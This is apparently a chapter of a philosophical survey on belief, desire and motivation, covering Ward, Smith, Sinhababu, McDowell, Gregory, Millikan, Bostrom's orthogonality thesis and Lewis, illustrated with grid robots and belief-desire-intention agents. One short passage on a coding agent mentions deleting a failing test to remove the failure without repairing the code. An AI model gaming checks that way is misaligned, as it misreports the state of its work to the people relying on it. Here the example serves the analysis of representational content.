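On one reading, Price proposes that directive content is present when the same movement serves different purposes on different occasions. Ward objects that a bacterium whips its flagellum to escape danger, find food and reach light, and might do all this with very simple machinery. Whether a representation controls a movement should depend on what goes on inside the organism.

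On Ward's criterion, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. Her example is a cook who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner. The cook might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on how much time and money is available. The intention explains why the cook would get the ingredient in any of these situations. Similarly, a state of a monkey's premotor cortex can produce a grasp with different fingers and from different starting positions. The heart and the motoneuron don't meet the criterion because each has only one way of producing its effect.

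"Specific" means, roughly, that small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. The cerebellum keeps a person balanced while she throws a ball, but its balancing states don't represent throwing, because they contribute to almost everything she does. The word "can" means that a state that has always produced a grasp in the same way still qualifies if it would produce one differently after the loss of a finger.

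Ward's account seems to contradict a tradition that began with David Lewis's work on signals. On that view, a signal is an order when its receiver always responds in the same way, and a report when the response varies with the situation. Ward replies that these authors assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. She argues that a constant response can't make something a representation, or the heart would be one. She adds that some of them may mean a constant outcome rather than a constant response, in which case they agree with her.

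The objection Ward finds hardest is about what counts as a different behaviour. A motoneuron can release its chemical signal at different junctions with the muscle, and a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If these are different behaviours, triggers count as representations again. Ward sketches two replies. The purpose of the explanation might fix how finely to divide behaviour, but then whether something is a representation depends on who is asking and why. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. She admits that this may be circular, or may just move the problem. Her criterion settles clear cases but will leave some others undecided.

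### Turning the criterion into a test

Ward doesn't apply her criterion to AI, but it suggests a three-step experiment. Suppose a researcher studying the single-network version of the grid robot has found a pattern of activity that is present whenever the robot is heading for the top-right square.

1. *Change the route.* There are six shortest routes from the bottom-left square to the top-right one, and a wall directly above the start leaves three. The researcher builds the wall and checks whether the robot still arrives, and whether the same pattern is present on the way.
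2. *Put the pattern in by hand.* The pattern might accompany the journey without causing it. The researcher therefore records it on one run and copies it into runs that start from other squares, where the robot would otherwise have gone somewhere else. If the pattern is directive, the robot should now go to the top-right square from each of them.
3. *Change the pattern.* Copying in the pattern from journeys to the top-left square should send the robot there instead. If every change merely makes the robot's movements erratic, the pattern is more like the balancing states of the cerebellum.

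A robot that follows a stored arrow in each square shows why watching behaviour isn't enough. It looks flexible because it reaches the charger from any starting square, but each arrow is a trigger that produces one move. If a wall blocks an arrow, the robot keeps pushing against the wall until someone intervenes. One could claim that the whole set of arrows is a single state that passes the test, since it brings the robot to the charger by many routes. This raises the problem of how finely to divide things again, this time for states, and the robot's failure at the wall suggests that the claim is at best partly true.

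For the coding agent, changing the route might mean locking the file it would normally edit, so that it has to fix the fault elsewhere. The choice of routes also affects which outcome the researcher can identify. Deleting a failing test removes the failure without repairing the code. If a state leads the agent to delete the test whenever that is easiest, the outcome it produces is "no failing tests", and it would be wrong to describe its content as "working code".

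A belief can pass all three steps. Suppose the pattern represents where the charger is, and the robot always goes to the charger. Copying in the pattern for "the charger is in the top-left square" will then send the robot to that square by whatever route is open. Ward mentions that the philosopher Kim Sterelny uses independence from particular behaviours as a mark of *belief*. The test therefore can't by itself separate belief from desire, though this is no objection to Ward's criterion, since she allows one state both to carry information and to direct action.

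To separate them, the researcher again needs runs in which the robot isn't heading for the charger, perhaps after training it to avoid chargers when its battery is full. Copying in the pattern will then keep the robot out of that square if the pattern is a belief about the charger, and bring it there if the pattern sets the destination. But if the robot always heads for chargers, the researcher can't run this test, and the pattern may both be a belief about the charger and set the destination.

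## The Humean view that belief and desire are separate causes of action

Michael Smith defended the Humean view in the 1987 paper where he also gave his test for direction of fit. His argument starts from what it is to act for a reason, so if it works, it applies to all agents, not only people. It is about motivating reasons, the states of mind that explain why someone acted, whether or not anything justified the action.

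1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must be made to fit.
3. A state that the world must be made to fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a desire.

Premise 1 reflects the way people explain actions by saying what they were for. Nora, for example, fills the kettle to make tea. If a muscle spasm had jerked her arm towards the tap, the movement would have had a cause but no goal, and nobody would ask for her reason.

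Premise 2 depends on direction of fit. As Smith (1988) puts it in *Reason and Desire*, a mismatch with the world is a reason to change a belief but not to change a goal, so no belief could amount to having a goal.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Smith says only that it "seems plausible" that desires are the only states the world is supposed to fit. Intentions are an obvious counterexample, since Nora's intention to make tea also persists until there is tea. A Humean can reply that "desire" here covers every state of having a goal, but that risks making the thesis true by definition, which Holton warns against.

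The argument also doesn't show that the desire is a separate state from the belief. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith adds that one state couldn't have both directions of fit towards the same proposition, because given a perception that the proposition was false, it would have to tend both to disappear and to persist. This doesn't rule out Gregory's tea drinker, because the two directions of fit are towards different propositions: he believes that he has a reason to drink tea, and this belief moves him to drink it. Smith also changes the sense of "direction of fit", since premise 2 is about what would be a ground for changing a state, while this argument is about what tends to happen to it.

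A common objection is that people rarely think about their desires when making decisions. Someone who stops to help a stranger thinks about the stranger. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, accepts this and says that the desire is in the background. The helper attends to the stranger's need, but it moves him only because he has a desire to help people in need.

### Same beliefs, different desires

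Humeans have a more direct argument that belief and desire are separate. Sinhababu (2008) points out in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* that two people with exactly the same beliefs may act very differently if they want different things.

Sinhababu's later paper builds on a story by the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta grew up comfortably in a small town. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who have lung disease, low wages and an employer that breaks the law to keep out a union. She is shocked, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Sinhababu adds a man called Pinkerton, who sees the same film and pictures the workers' situation just as vividly. But Pinkerton dislikes working-class people and is something of a sadist, so he looks for a summer job helping the company intimidate the union.

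Humeans claim that for any belief, we can imagine someone who has it but isn't motivated to act. If a belief were also a desire, nobody could have it without being motivated, so no belief is a desire.

Moral beliefs are the hard case for the Humean. Pinkerton shares Roberta's beliefs about lungs and wages but perhaps not her belief that she ought to help, and an opponent can say that anyone who really believed that would be moved. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, imagines a rational mantis from Mars that knows it would be wrong to eat Pigden's brains, likes the taste of brains and has no desire to do what is right. If such a creature is possible, even moral beliefs can fail to motivate. But the two sides disagree about whether it is possible, so imagining it does little to resolve the dispute. Depression gives the Humean a more realistic case. A depressed man may still believe that he ought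 to answer his sister's letters and feel no inclination to do it, although an opponent can always say that he has a faint inclination he doesn't notice.

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about kinds of state. It may be possible to have a certain belief without any desire, and yet a single state in a particular person or machine could be both a belief and a desire. Similarly, a corkscrew needn't be a bottle opener, but a waiter's folding knife is both. So an engineer who can imagine a network with the map but not the goal still doesn't know how her own network stores either.

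### Where new desires come from

Smith's argument does not limit how people acquire desires. He thinks someone who believes she would want something if she were fully rational can come to want it because of that belief, without any earlier desire. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, points out that rationalists can therefore accept Smith's argument. They agree that Roberta wants to help by the time she acts, and claim only that her belief that she ought to help could have produced that desire.

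Sinhababu thinks this gives up what mattered in Hume, since it lets reason create and destroy the passions it was supposed to serve. His own version of the Humean theory therefore limits how reasoning can change desires. According to his *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), which summarises his 2017 book, reasoning creates a desire for a means only by combining a desire for an end with a belief that the means would make the end more likely. It removes the desire for the means only by breaking up that combination. For example, Nora wants tea and believes that boiling water will help, so she comes to want boiling water. If she finds that the tea caddy is empty, she may stop wanting boiling water, but she still wants tea.

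On this view, Roberta must have had a relevant desire before she saw the film. Sinhababu finds evidence of one in her shock, because when people already want there to be less of something, they are upset to learn that there is more of it than they thought. Darwall objected that if Roberta already wanted to relieve suffering, she would have given some thought to how to do it. Sinhababu replies that he strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, but on most days he doesn't think about it because he has no reason to believe she is in danger.

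Sinhababu also appeals to desire to explain cases in which people seem to set their desires aside. T. M. Scanlon describes the chair of a philosophy department who stands to gain personally from an official decision. The chair leaves his own interests out of the decision instead of weighing them against the department's. Scanlon calls this bracketing, and thinks a theory of competing desires can't explain it. Sinhababu replies that the chair also has a strong aversion to letting his own interests decide official matters. Because the chair knows this about himself, giving a job to a friend seems impossible to him, and people don't weigh options they know they can't have. This explanation works for a chair who is sure of himself. It works less well for a new chair who already understands that friendship is irrelevant but doesn't yet know whether he can resist the temptation.

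Weakness of will is a better case for the theory. Sinhababu gives the example of watching a repeat of *Buffy* at two in the morning. He tells himself that he should go to bed because he has a workshop in the morning, but he keeps watching for another hour. He explains this by arguing that vivid images strengthen a desire, and only the programme is in front of him. In the 2009 paper, vividness increases a desire's power to move someone more than its power to direct attention. The calmer desire to attend the workshop can therefore still direct his thoughts, and so his judgement about what he should do, while the desire to watch keeps him on the sofa. In the *Précis*, Sinhababu drops this difference and has vividness strengthen all of a desire's effects in proportion. His judgement that he ought to be doing something else is then a belief that can't move him by itself.

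Much of his case against the rationalists rests on simplicity. Both sides use desires to explain what hungry and thirsty people do, so a theory that also explains Roberta's motivation with desires is simpler than one that adds a way for beliefs to produce new motives. May doubts that this counts for much. Psychologists who studied memory concluded that there are several kinds, and the rationalist adds only another way for a belief to lead to a desire, not a new kind of mental state. Roberta's shock is stronger evidence for the Humean view than simplicity is, provided that a belief can't upset anyone without a desire.

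### Is the desire only a way of describing the action?

Thomas Nagel raised a different worry in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose a man goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. It follows that he wants not to be hungry tomorrow, since we would say that of anyone who went shopping for this reason. Nagel agrees, but he thinks the desire is only a logically necessary condition of the action and needn't be one of its causes. The thought of tomorrow's hunger alone may have caused the man to go shopping.

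Pigden replies that Nagel's conclusion doesn't follow. A desire may cause an action even if we infer the desire from the action, just as time in the sun causes a woman's sunburn even though we infer from the sunburn that she has been in the sun. At most, he says, Nagel has refuted one rather silly argument for the Humean view, which infers that a desire was a cause of the action simply because we can always ascribe one.

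Humeans still need some sign of the desire other than the action it is supposed to explain. Sinhababu answers that desires do more than move people to act. Someone who is hungry is pleased to hear that dinner is coming and disappointed to hear that it isn't. He notices food that other people overlook, and the smell of cooking makes all this stronger. If the Humean theory is true, every state that moves people to act should have effects of this kind.

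Sinhababu tests this on the feeling of obligation, which many philosophers have thought unlike desire. A lecturer has promised to return his students' papers by morning, and friends invite him to a party. He might turn them down and say that he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Yet he feels anxious when he imagines facing the students without their papers, and would be relieved to be let off the promise. Someone fleeing a swarm of bees has the same feelings, and Humeans and their opponents agree that he is motivated by an aversion to being stung. Sinhababu counts aversions as desires, and thinks that "want" in the lecturer's remark covers only the pleasant kind of desire.

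This means the theory could turn out to be false, because somebody might pursue a goal without any of these effects. But Sinhababu also says in the *Précis* that purely compulsive behaviour without the feelings isn't intentional action. If he dismissed every apparent counterexample on this ground, the claim would again be true by definition. To avoid that, he needs a way to tell which behaviour is intentional before checking for the feelings.

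### Machines with separate beliefs and goals

Nagel's worry is easy to answer for a machine with labelled parts. The engineer knows which part holds the goal before the machine acts, and can change that part alone to see whether the behaviour changes. Several standard designs deliberately keep the goal separate from the information.

The simplest is the expected-utility agent. It gives every possible outcome $o$ a probability, which depends on the action $a$, and a utility, a number for how desirable the outcome is. It then takes the action with the highest total:

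$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a robot can go to a charger one square away, which works half the time, or to one three squares away, which works nine times in ten. A full battery has a utility of 10, and each square of travel subtracts 1. The near charger has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4$ and the far one $0.9 \times 10 - 3 = 6$, so the robot goes to the far one. If it learns that somebody has repaired the near charger, which now also works nine times in ten, that charger's expected utility rises to 8 and the robot goes there instead, although only a probability has changed. The robot would also go there if the probabilities stayed the same and its owner changed only the utilities, making each square of travel subtract 3, since the expected utilities would then be 2 for the near charger and 0 for the far one.

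Sinhababu similarly describes human motivation as growing with the strength of the desire and the probability that the action will satisfy it. This doesn't show that the robot has desires in his sense, because in the dissertation he holds that desires necessarily cause pleasure when their satisfaction comes to seem more likely, and nothing in the formula causes pleasure.

A more elaborate design came from philosophy. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that people need intentions as well as beliefs and desires because they have limited time to think. Someone who has decided to go to the library stops comparing it with other ways to spend the afternoon and works out how to get there. In papers from 1991 and 1995, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed this idea into the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which represents the three separately.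 A BDI program repeatedly takes in new information, finds the courses of action that its beliefs and desires allow, adopts some of them as intentions and carries out the next step. It also drops intentions that it has fulfilled or that have become impossible.

One of Rao and Georgeff's examples was an air-traffic system tested at Sydney airport, with a software agent for each arriving aircraft. An agent might have a belief about the wind, a desire to land at a certain time and an intention to follow a certain flight path. When the wind changes, the agent has to update its belief and may have to change its flight path, but it can keep the same desired landing time. Designers can also choose how readily an agent drops an intention. An agent with "blind" commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, while a "single-minded" agent also drops the intention if it believes success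 is impossible.

BDI agents keep beliefs and desires apart, as Humeans would expect, but they also have a third kind of state, intentions. Sinhababu denies that people need a third kind. He thinks that an intention to go to the library consists of a desire to go and a belief that a certain step would help in some future situation. The desire and belief count as an intention only if they would lead the person to take that step as soon as they believed the situation had arrived. On his view, intending to go makes people think about how to get there because desires direct attention. Even if he is right about people, a designer may want to store intentions separately so that the program doesn't have to reconsider all its options at every step.

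### Changing the goal and keeping the map

The robot on the three-by-three grid shows why it helps to keep beliefs and desires separate. Its destination has been the top-right square, but its owner now wants it to go to the bottom-right square. Nothing else in the room has changed.

Suppose the robot plans its routes from a map and a stored destination. The map lists 24 moves, one in each direction between each of the 12 pairs of neighbouring squares. These moves are all still correct, so the owner changes only the destination. The robot can then work out a new route before it moves.

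A robot that follows arrows has no separate destination to change, so its arrows have to change instead. If its old rule was to go up to the top row and then right, only the arrows in the top-left and top-middle squares still lie on a shortest route. The other five squares it might start from need new arrows. The top-right square, where the run used to end, had no arrow and now needs one. A robot that stores a Q value for each move has no separate destination to change either. It needs 22 values, because it never has to move out of the destination. Eight of the old values are still correct, all for moves that end in the middle row, which is equally far from the old and new destinations.

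| What the robot stores | Entries needed | Still correct | To be replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and destination | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Arrows | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Q values | 22 | 8 | 14 |

Without a map, the robot has to learn the new arrows by moving around. In the simplest form of Q-learning, it first has to reach the new corner by chance, and then the effect of the reward spreads back only one move at a time. The difference grows with the size of the grid. On a 100 by 100 grid, the same change of corner would still mean changing one entry for the planner, but 9,900 of the other robot's 9,999 arrows. How much has to change also depends on the new goal. On the small grid, if the owner had chosen the top-left square, only two squares would have needed new arrows.

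As long as the destination stays the same, the robot with arrows does just as well as the planner and computes less on the way. So a machine can be built with separate beliefs and goals, and this is useful if its goals are going to change, but a machine can be good at reaching a goal without that separation.

Storing the map separately doesn't guarantee that the robot learned it independently of its goal. The table is based on a complete map. If the robot had recorded only the moves it made on its usual route, up the left side and along the top, its map would have four entries, none of which would lead to the bottom-right square. The owner could still change the destination by changing one entry, but the robot would have to explore before it could get there.

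## Views on which a belief can motivate

Suppose Nora sees her neighbour struggling up the stairs with a heavy bag and takes it from him. A Humean would say that she already wanted to help people in difficulty. Other philosophers think her belief that she ought to help could have moved her without any earlier desire, but they differ on whether the belief produces a desire, makes one unnecessary or is itself a desire. In *The Nature of Motivation*, Noggle (1997) also found that the dispute with the Humeans had split into three versions, which differ over what the two sides disagree about.

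### Desires that come from beliefs

Nagel accepts that Nora wanted to help. But he distinguishes desires that come over people, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which people have because of something they believe. Nora wanted to help because the man needed help. That is also why she took the bag, so her desire adds nothing to the explanation.

Nagel thinks reason is at work even when people act on ordinary wants. A thirsty man wants to put a coin in a drinks machine. A Humean would say that his thirst and his belief about the machine caused this desire. Nagel replies that thirst could also cause a man to want to put a coin in a pencil sharpener, perhaps after malicious conditioning, and that this would be a compulsion. The man at the drinks machine must therefore also see the coin as a means to a drink and treat that as a reason to use it.

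Finlay (2023) reports in *Motivation to the Means* that Nagel and Christine Korsgaard conclude that people have a faculty of practical reason, which responds to norms that don't depend on their desires. If this faculty can move the man to use the machine, it might also move Nora to help. Finlay disagrees. He analyzes wanting something as mental activity aimed at bringing it about, so wanting a drink already includes some motivation to take the means. This is a good answer about means, but it doesn't settle the case of the man who shops today because he will be hungry tomorrow, since the two sides disagree about whether he had the end of not being hungry tomorrow before he thought about it.

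Nagel still treats belief and desire as separate states. An engineer could build the grid robot to fit his view by letting certain map entries, such as the charger's location, overwrite the stored destination.

### Acting on a fact

Jonathan Dancy and T. M. Scanlon don't think the explanation needs a separate desire. Dancy's view in *Practical Reality* (2000) implies that Nora's reason for taking the bag was that it was too heavy for her neighbour, which is a fact about him and the bag. She had to believe this before she could act on it, but she was moved by what she believed rather than by her believing it. If we add that she wanted to help, we are only saying that she was moved to help.

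In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon applies a similar idea to thirst, which looks like a clear case of desire. A thirsty woman has a dry throat, believes that a drink would be pleasant and takes this as a reason to drink. Scanlon thinks that taking it as a reason is what moves her.

In *Moral Motivation*, Michael Huemer tries to explain why the Humean view seems so obvious. Someone at a station who believes that the airport train is about to leave can't tell from this alone whether to get on it. Most beliefs are like that, but the belief that it would be good to go to the airport does favour an action. *The Rational Significance of Desire* (Archer 2013) gives another example, a taxpayer who decides not to cheat because he believes he has a duty not to. Huemer is right that Humeans can't rely on examples like the train. But a belief can favour an action without moving anyone to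 do it, just as a robot can have a destination stored and not go there because its planner never reads it.

Dancy's view faces a further problem when the belief is false. If the bag was full of pillows, it wasn't too heavy, so there was no such fact to move Nora. Dancy replies that we can still explain her action by citing the consideration she acted on, even though it was false. It seems simpler to say that her believing it explains what she did. This would concede something about the role of facts, but it wouldn't concede Hume's view, because the explanation would still contain no desire.

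### Seeing what kindness requires

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes a kind person as someone who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and whose reason for acting is that it does. If Nora had also needed an incentive, such as a good reputation, taking the bag wouldn't have been an act of kindness. McDowell concludes that her sensitivity to the situation fully explains what she did. Her way of seeing it is what Altham calls a besire.

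Suppose another tenant sees the same man with the same bag and walks past. If the tenant sees exactly what Nora sees, something else must explain her action, and a Humean would say it is a desire. McDowell denies that the tenant sees exactly what she sees. Following Aristotle, he says that a desire, perhaps to get home, has clouded the tenant's appreciation of the situation. The tenant knows the man needs help but doesn't grasp this as Nora does.

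McDowell supports this with Aristotle's distinction between virtue and mere self-control. A self-controlled soldier feels inclined to run away but resists. A courageous soldier also cares about his life, but McDowell thinks he doesn't weigh the danger against his reason for staying. That reason "silences" the danger, so in that situation the danger isn't a reason to leave at all. Similarly, if the tenant still counts his tiredness as a reason to walk on, he doesn't see the situation as a fully kind person would.

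It is hard to find evidence of the clouding other than the tenant's failure to help. Humeans face a similar complaint when they infer a desire only from the action it is supposed to explain.

A Humean could also try to divide Nora's state into a general principle, such as "help people in difficulty", and a belief that her neighbour is in difficulty. The principle would really be a desire, and only the belief would describe the world. McDowell replies that nobody can write down an adult's moral outlook as a set of rules, because any rules, however carefully drafted, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. But people can't always state their desires as rules either. A man may want his living room to look right without being able to say in advance what would make it look right.

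Simon Blackburn objects that besires would make it hard to criticise people. In his example, as Edwards describes it, boys at a boarding school tease a shy newcomer, and we want to distinguish their noticing that he is shy from their attitude to shyness. Edwards replies that a teacher could still ask the boys what they had noticed and then question their attitude to it. This reply works for a besire with distinguishable parts, but it is less help to McDowell, who says that the kind person's perception needs no added attitude.

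### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory keeps Hume's claim that only desires motivate but holds that desires are beliefs. According to his book *Desire as Belief* (2021), to desire something is to believe that you have a reason to bring it about. A reason here is any consideration, moral or not, that counts in favour of an action. He compares desire with disbelief, which is also a belief with a certain kind of content, since to disbelieve that it is raining is to believe that it isn't.

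His first argument combines two claims that philosophers usually think conflict. The first is that only desires, together with beliefs about means, can motivate. The second is that people's beliefs about their own reasons can motivate them. Both can be true if these beliefs are desires. The second claim is limited to people's own reasons because someone can believe that his friend has most reason to phone her mother without being at all inclined to do anything about it.

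The argument shows at most that some beliefs are desires. Gregory's second argument starts from desires instead. Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, though both would enjoy one equally. It seems more rational for Vernon to get one than for Jordan. Believing that he had a reason to get a milkshake would also make it more rational for Vernon to get one, and Gregory thinks the best explanation is that the desire and the belief are the same thing.

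This would also explain why people consult evidence when working out what they want. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory imagines offering someone a spare plane ticket to China. When asked whether she wants it, she thinks about the sights, the food and the weather. Allan Hazlett takes a partly similar view in a 2024 book, arguing that desires, like beliefs, can be accurate or inaccurate. Gregory (2026) reviews the book in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*.

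The reviewer of *Desire as Belief* in *Mind* doubts that only desires motivate. In the reviewer's example, Kunal is exhausted and says he doesn't much want to help at the soup kitchen, but he goes because he thinks he has most reason to help. Gregory could reply that if the kitchen had closed early, Kunal might have told his partner that he had wanted to go. The reviewer answers that "want" sometimes covers any state that gives a person a goal. Sinhababu's test relies on Kunal's feelings instead of the word "want". Disappointment at finding the kitchen closed would be a sign of a desire to help. Even relief might be a sign of an aversion to letting people down, so the case would be a clear problem for the Humean only if Kunal felt neither.

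The reviewer's other case is harder for Gregory. After working in hot sun, a man sees a vat of red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie. He feels strongly drawn to drink it, although he is sure that it would taste awful and that he has no reason to drink it. If this is a desire, Gregory has to say that the man also believes he has a weighty reason to drink the paint, which makes him implausibly incoherent. Gregory could call it mere thirst, but the paint also *looks* appealing. The case suggests that some desires are more like illusions than beliefs, because illusions can persist when the person knows better. David Lewis raised a separate, mathematical objection to treating desires as beliefs, which Gregory sets aside in his earlier paper.

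### Yielding to evidence and persisting

Smith's argument that besires are incoherent doesn't rule out Gregory's tea drinker, whose belief is about one thing and moves him to do another. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, gives the same reply for moral beliefs, such as the belief that adultery is wrong. A man who holds this belief would give it up if he found a decisive reason to think it false. The belief disposes him to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong, so he can remain disposed to be faithful after noticing he has been unfaithful.

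Gregory credits Little's *Virtue as knowledge* (1997) with the same point. It answers the charge of incoherence well, but it doesn't show that anybody has such a state, since a belief that adultery is wrong and a separate desire to be faithful would lead to the same behaviour.

### The judgement without the motivation

Depression is a harder case for these views. A depressed man may believe he ought to answer his sister's letters but feel no inclination to do it. Michael Stocker raised this objection, and Smith says such cases are common in moral experience.

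Little defends the idea that virtue is knowledge against objections from the philosophy of mind, and McDowell's account suggests a reply to this objection. On his account, someone who fully appreciates why he ought to write is moved to write, but someone who merely agrees that he ought to may not be. The depressed man may no longer fully appreciate why he ought to write. His sister's disappointment may not strike him as it once did, even if he can still describe it correctly.

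Bromwich adds that we observe only that depressed people *say* they still hold the judgement. Smith needs to show that depression has left their understanding intact. Bromwich cites studies in which depressed people had irrational thoughts and took an unduly negative view of themselves, their surroundings and their future. These findings weaken Smith's appeal to common experience, but they don't show that the man has lost this judgement. Depressed people often feel guilty, and a man who reproaches himself for not writing seems to understand that he ought to.

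Gregory replies by distinguishing wanting to do something from being motivated to do it, so his reply doesn't depend on any loss of understanding. He compares desire to beer, which can make people drunk but doesn't always. On this view, the depressed man still wants to write, but his desire isn't having its usual effect. Humeans need a similar distinction, because depression can also stop people from doing what they plainly want to do, such as getting out of the house. The reply is harder to accept for anyone who thinks a moral judgement guarantees some motivation.

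Edwards reports Zangwill's objection that motivation can vary while a judgement stays the same, even without depression. On Tuesday, John sees a billboard about poverty in Haiti and judges that he should give to Oxfam. He is strongly moved to give, but his phone is dead. On Wednesday he makes the same judgement but is only slightly moved. Zangwill explains this by a change in John's desires. McDowell could say instead that John appreciated the poverty less clearly on Wednesday. A Humean can also explain the change by the fading of the billboard image in John's mind, since Sinhababu thinks vivid images strengthen desires. The example therefore doesn't decide between McDowell and the Humean.

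### The hen, the bee and the plan for the afternoon

Gregory doubts that animals have beliefs about reasons, so he grants them only states that resemble desires. Millikan, by contrast, thinks that states that both describe the world and direct action are easiest to find in simple animals. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal that faces both ways in the *Doctor Dolittle* stories.

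When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come. Her call has both descriptive content, that there is food here, and directive content, that the chicks should come and eat. Millikan thinks it more reasonable to suppose that the call leads directly to the action, although a chick could in principle form a belief about where the food is, combine it with a desire to eat and infer what to do. Similarly, a honeybee's dance varies with the location of the nectar, and the other bees' flight varies with the dance. There is some evidence that the dance leads a bee to mark the nectar on an internal map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there, Millikan says, the mark too is a pushmi-pullyu representation.

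She insists that these are simpler than beliefs or desires, not combinations of the two, because an animal can't use a pure description until it can combine it with a goal. She therefore expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later. One benefit of separating them is flexibility. For a bee to also use the mark to avoid the flowers, perhaps because a spider was there, it would have to store the location separately from the instruction to fly to it.

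Millikan suggests that human intentions may also both describe and direct. If Nora intends to go to the library this afternoon, the intention guides her there, and she can also infer from it that she won't be free to meet a friend. A second representation of the same plan would be redundant. Unlike the hen's call, the intention describes and directs the same thing. Smith's argument doesn't rule this out, though it seems to. Nora's being at the library is still in the future, so she can't yet perceive that the description is false. If she takes a wrong turning, she corrects her route and keeps both the intention and the expectation. If she learns that the library is shut, she drops both.

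Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that the core of theories like Millikan's implies that *all* representations are pushmi-pullyu. If so, they can't be a primitive kind that came before beliefs and desires. On Ward's criterion, the hen's call would be only a trigger if it sets off one fixed movement, so an observer would need to check whether the chicks can reach the food in different ways. Millikan's examples still show what a besire could be without any moral judgement, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks contain such states.

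### Would a clever machine act on moral truths?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, brings AI into this dispute with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", such as making as many paperclips as possible. By "intelligence" he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

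If some moral beliefs motivate, however, a machine intelligent enough to learn moral truths might have to act on them. The philosopher John Danaher, whom *Superintelligence 9* quotes, calls this the motivating belief objection. Hume's theory would answer it, and Bostrom says that his thesis "can draw support from" that theory but "does not presuppose it". He gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

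1. An agent of any intelligence might pursue any course of action if it had standing desires of "sufficient, overriding strength".
2. Even arbitrarily high intelligence might not require an agent to acquire the beliefs that motivate.
3. It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system with nothing clearly like human beliefs and desires, and to make it pursue any given goal.

Bostrom adds that even if nobody could fully understand moral facts without acting on them, a machine might plan perfectly yet lack the faculty needed to understand them. He mentions Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan well.

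Gregory's view, if true, creates a problem for the first of these ways. He thinks the strength of a desire depends on how weighty the person believes the reason to be. An overriding desire to make paperclips would then be a belief that there is overwhelming reason to make them. If that belief is false, a machine that is very good at discovering the truth might well give it up, and would then lose the desire too.

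Bostrom could fall back on the second way. To predict people, a machine would have to learn a lot about what they think they have reason to do. But on Gregory's view, beliefs about other people's reasons don't motivate, so the machine could know why Nora should help her neighbour and have no inclination to help him. This answer is weaker if moral truths give reasons to every agent. Bostrom would then have to say that the machine could be arbitrarily intelligent without ever learning that it has these reasons itself.

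The third way avoids the problem if engineers can build a machine whose goals don't depend on its beliefs about reasons. The grid robot with a separate map and destination is a small example. Its owner could add a map entry stating that the robot has a reason to go to the bottom-left square, and the planner would still take it to the stored destination. A critic might say that the entry isn't a real belief about reasons, because a real one would move the robot. That would make the example consistent with the claim that such beliefs motivate, but it wouldn't change where the robot goes. The example is less helpful for understanding trained language models, because their developers don't give them a separate store for goals.

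## Lewis's argument against treating desire as belief

Gregory sets aside David Lewis's mathematical objection to treating desires as beliefs. If it worked against every such view, there would be little point in debating examples like the depressed man or the vat of red paint. Lewis's 1988 paper *Desire as Belief*, which shares its title with Gregory's later book, begins with a department choosing between two job candidates, Neiss and Meane. Suppose Nora has a vote. Neiss is affable and an old friend of hers, while Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. She votes for Meane because she believes it would be good if Meane got the job.

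An anti-Humean would say that Nora's belief moved her against her desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that Nora acted on a cold desire to hire the best candidate. The anti-Humean could accept this and add that the cold desire comes with the belief, so that no rational person could have one without the other. Lewis tries to show that this connection is impossible if beliefs and desires come in degrees.

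### Jeffrey's measure of desirability

He used the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). It gives each statement $A$ a probability $P(A)$, for how strongly the person believes it, and a desirability $V(A)$, for how much she wants it to be true. The desirability is the average value of the ways $A$ could be true, weighted by how probable each would be if $A$ were true:

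$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,V(A \wedge S_i)$$

Exactly one of the possibilities $S_i$ is the case. Suppose that if Meane gets the job, the department has a 0.8 probability of doing better work, which Nora values at 10, and a 0.2 probability of breaking up because of quarrels, which she values at −5. The desirability of Meane getting the job is then $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$.

The formula has the same form as the one for the robot that chose between chargers, but it applies to any statement, including ones about the weather. (Different pairs of $P$ and $V$ can fit the same preferences, a complication that doesn't affect Lewis's proof.)

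### The equation and the contradiction

In its simplest version, the thesis Lewis attacked treats every outcome as either good or not, and measures desirability from 0 to 1. For each statement $A$ there is supposed to be another statement, $A^*$, meaning roughly "it would be good if $A$", such that for every rational person

$$V(A) = P(A^*)$$

If Nora is 70% sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, she wants it to degree 0.7. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out that $A^*$ is fixed first and then has to fit every rational state of mind. Lewis's proof requires only the weaker assumption that $A^*$ stays the same when one person learns something.

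His original proof was complicated. Lewis's *Desire as belief II* (1999), a paper that first appeared in 1996, has a shorter one.

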